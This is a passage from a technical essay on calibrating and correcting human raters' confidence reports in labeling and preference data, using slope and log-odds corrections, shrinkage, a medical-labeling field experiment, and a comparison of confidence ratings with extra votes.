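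Probabilities from models can also differ widely from human judgment. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked people to relabel ambiguous computer-generated digits whose original labels came from a model. The most common human label differed from the model's label for about a third of the images. Pairs on which a reward model is almost certain, like those in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, can't show how raters report a probability of 60 or 80 percent.

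### Correcting one rater's reports

Suppose a rater has reported her confidence on 20 panel pairs, always for the answer the panel preferred. The panel's shares average 0.80 and her reports average 0.70. The shares are 0.30 above the middle and her reports 0.20, so her slope is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. The project can correct her later reports with

corrected report = 0.5 + (report - 0.5)/slope.

A report of 0.65 becomes about 0.725. This is a one-number version of the correction curve that Offerman and colleagues draw for each person.

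A straight line fails near the ends of the scale, where it would turn a report of 0.90 into 1.10. The project can avoid this by working with log odds. If all the panel shares are close to 0.80, their log odds are 1.39 and the log odds of her typical report are 0.85, which gives a slope of 0.61. Dividing the log odds of her reports by this slope turns 0.65 into 0.73 and 0.90 into 0.97. This form is exactly right for a person with constant absolute risk aversion A who is paid by the logarithmic rule. It follows from Chambers and colleagues' formula for that rule that the log odds of her report equal the log odds of her belief divided by 1 + A × C, where C is the size of the payments.

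Twenty items are too few for a precise correction. If her reports scatter around their usual level with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.034 for their average and 0.11 for the straight-line slope. The 95 percent interval for the slope runs from 0.45 to 0.89, so the corrected value of her 0.65 could be from 0.67 to 0.84.

The project can improve the estimate by moving it toward the group's average, a method called shrinkage. Suppose raters' true slopes average 0.85 and have a standard deviation of 0.15. Her own estimate then gets a weight of

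0.15²/(0.15² + 0.11²) = 0.64,

and the group average gets the remaining 0.36. Her slope becomes 0.73, and her report of 0.65 becomes 0.705. With 100 known items, her own estimate would get a weight of 0.90.

Even with the right slope, correction can make a single report less accurate. At a share of 0.80, dividing by 0.67 removes the bias of 0.10 but increases the scatter from 0.15 to 0.225, so the mean squared error rises from 0.033 to 0.051. Averaging reduces scatter but not bias, so if raters share this slope, correction makes the average more accurate once a pair has three or more reports.

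If a rater answers exactly 50 percent every time, her slope is zero and the formula divides by zero. Her reports don't distinguish a close pair from a clear one. The project can still use her choices between A and B, but it can't recover her confidence. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, handled flat stretches of a person's curve by assigning the average belief for that stretch. This can be right on average, but it gives every item in the stretch the same value.

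They estimated each curve from nine choices among gambles with stated odds, and excluded three of their 21 participants because their curves fell at some point. For the others, the correction changed reports by 3.6 percentage points on average, up for some and down for others, so the overall average moved only from 60.8 to 60.3 percent. A project should therefore check whether correction reduces error on a set-aside group of items with known answers before correcting thousands of ratings.

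### Correcting the average instead

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested corrections on DiagnosUs, a working platform for medical labeling. Their 290 participants looked for blasts, a type of cancerous white blood cell, which appeared in 20 percent of the unlabeled images. A third of the images shown had known labels and gave participants feedback. Some groups answered yes or no, while others reported a probability and received a score under the binarized quadratic rule. The researchers corrected the probabilities with

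log odds of corrected report = a × log odds of report + b.

The number a stretches or shrinks the reports, and b corrects a general leaning toward one answer. (In preference data, b could correct a habit of favoring the answer on the left.)

When the known images also contained 20 percent blasts, participants missed 35 to 40 percent of blasts before correction. Fitting a and b separately for each person raised the miss rate to about 60 percent. Averaging nine corrected reports per image hardly helped, but refitting a and b to the averages lowered the miss rate to about 9 percent, with false alarms on about 3 percent of healthy cells.

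Individual correction may have failed partly because there was too little data. Participants had to judge at least 200 images, so some corrections rested on about 67 known images, only 13 of them blasts. Separately, averaging people's reports can understate their combined evidence. When only one cell in five is a blast, a well-calibrated person with weak evidence should rarely report more than 50 percent. If nine people each have different weak evidence, all of it together can justify much more certainty, but the average of their reports stays low.

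Epping and colleagues recommend correcting pooled reports rather than relying on corrections to each person's reports. Their results support correcting the average, which is the number the model learns from. But they corrected averages only after correcting each person's reports, so we can't tell from the experiment whether that first step helped. They also awarded prizes by leaderboard rank, which can reward exaggeration even when the scoring rule is proper.

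The mix of known items affected the judgments themselves. When half of the known images showed blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the unlabeled images were the same. A labeling project that gives feedback mainly on lopsided pairs might lead raters to expect them everywhere.

Once the main work has begun, a project can check its raters as a group without a panel. For example, it could take 1,000 pairs on which raters reported 70 percent for A and ask one randomly chosen second rater to vote on each. If 80 percent of these votes go to A, the reports are about 10 points too low, with a standard error of 1.3 points. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that calibrating an AI model against one annotation per item worked as well as using every annotator's answer. Models calibrated on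 majority votes could look accurate while misstating how much people disagreed.

### What the reports can't reveal

These corrections assume that raters treat known items and real ones alike. They may not, because a rater has no stake in a jar of marbles but may care whether her own label is right. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, derives what this does to a report under the binarized rule. Let k be the value she places on winning the prize if her label is right, divided by its value if the label is wrong. Then

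reported odds = believed odds × k.

A rater who reports 80 percent may believe 80 percent and have a k of 1, believe 67 percent and have a k of 2, or believe 89 percent and have a k of one half. She would make the same choices among bets on the label in all three cases, so observing more of these choices can't show which belief she holds. Economists call this the identification problem, and users of scoring rules usually avoid it by assuming that k is 1.

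One extra choice can reveal the direction of the error. The project needs an action that makes the event more likely and that the rater doesn't care about for its own sake. If the event is that an expert agrees with her label, the action might be to show the expert her notes. She chooses between two coin tosses:

- On heads she wins the prize and the expert sees her notes, and on tails neither happens.
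- On heads she wins the prize, and on tails the expert sees her notes.

If money is worth more to her when the expert agrees, she prefers the toss that combines the prize with the notes, and her earlier report was too high. If she prefers to keep them apart, her report was too low. Tsakas proves this but doesn't test it on people. The choice also doesn't show how large the error is.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows how to recover the belief itself. In the labeling example, the project tells the rater that a coin toss will decide whether the expert sees her notes. It then asks how likely it is that the expert saw them if he agrees with her, and how likely if he disagrees. Once she takes the expert's verdict as given, she has no stake in the coin, so an ordinary payment rule can make honest answers pay. If a and b are the odds in her two answers, her belief that the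 expert will agree without seeing the notes is

(1 - b)/(a - b).

Suppose a rater expects an 80 percent chance of agreement without the notes and a 90 percent chance with them. Her honest answers are 53 and 33 percent, and the formula returns 80. If she rounds her answers to 55 and 35, the formula returns about 67. Since most people round to multiples of five, removing the stake is more practical than measuring it. To remove it, the project can stop paying an accuracy bonus on items that have a confidence bonus, and avoid using those items to decide which raters to keep.

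Without known items, even the direction of an error can be unclear, which is partly why Danz and colleagues failed to reconstruct undistorted answers in their tournament experiment.

### One confidence rating or five more votes

A project could also spend the money on more votes. When 80 percent of people prefer A, the average of n votes has an expected squared error of 0.16/n. Suppose that a confidence report has the Pittsburgh bias of 0.087 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which is an assumption. Its mean squared error is

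0.087² + 0.15² = 0.030.

The report is therefore worth about five votes.

To check the assumed scatter, the project can have raters judge some pairs twice without seeing their earlier answers. If the differences between the two reports have a standard deviation of 0.21, each report has a scatter of 0.15. The true scatter may be higher, since a rater can make the same mistake twice. For reward modeling, Ghafouri and colleagues similarly propose separating variation due to inconsistency from real differences in preference, and suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight.

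How many votes a report is worth depends on how evenly the pair splits opinion. On an evenly split pair, center bias causes no error, and a report with the same scatter is worth 11 votes. At a true share of 95 percent, votes are already precise and center bias is larger. If the pull toward the middle is as strong as it was at 80 percent in Pittsburgh, a report is worth only 1.2 votes. Reports also lose their advantage as their number grows, because they share a bias. At a share of 80 percent, 19 votes are more accurate than 19 reports.

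The calculation fails most seriously when the rater's belief is badly calibrated. If she honestly thinks that 55 percent of people prefer A when 80 percent do, her report is worth less than two votes. If she is off by more than 37 points, it is worth less than one. A bonus for honesty can't fix this, and a correction based on marbles would miss it. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), several studies have found that annotators' confidence scores are usually reliable, but unskilled people tend to overestimate themselves. The least skilled raters may therefore supply the most confident wrong labels.

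Pavlovic and colleagues avoid numerical ratings because people are often poorly calibrated when giving them. The research they cite found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions and much more when people had to give numerical ranges, so poor calibration may be less of a problem when raters compare two answers. Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to mark each possible digit in an image as "yes", "no" or "unsure", and averaged about six people's answers per image into a soft label. Counting "unsure" as half a "yes" instead of a full one made no consistent difference to the accuracy of models trained on the labels. As with the photographs that Collins and colleagues used, most of the useful information may have come from which options people considered possible.

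In the field experiment on blood cells, when the known images contained 20 percent blasts, the average of nine yes-or-no votes missed 28 percent of blasts, and the average of nine uncorrected probabilities missed far fewer. When answers are long, asking for a probability also takes less time than collecting more votes. In Burdea and Woon's study, a probability report took 7 to 9 seconds. If reading and comparing two answers takes a minute, five more votes take five minutes of work, while a probability from a rater who has already read the answers might add less than ten seconds.
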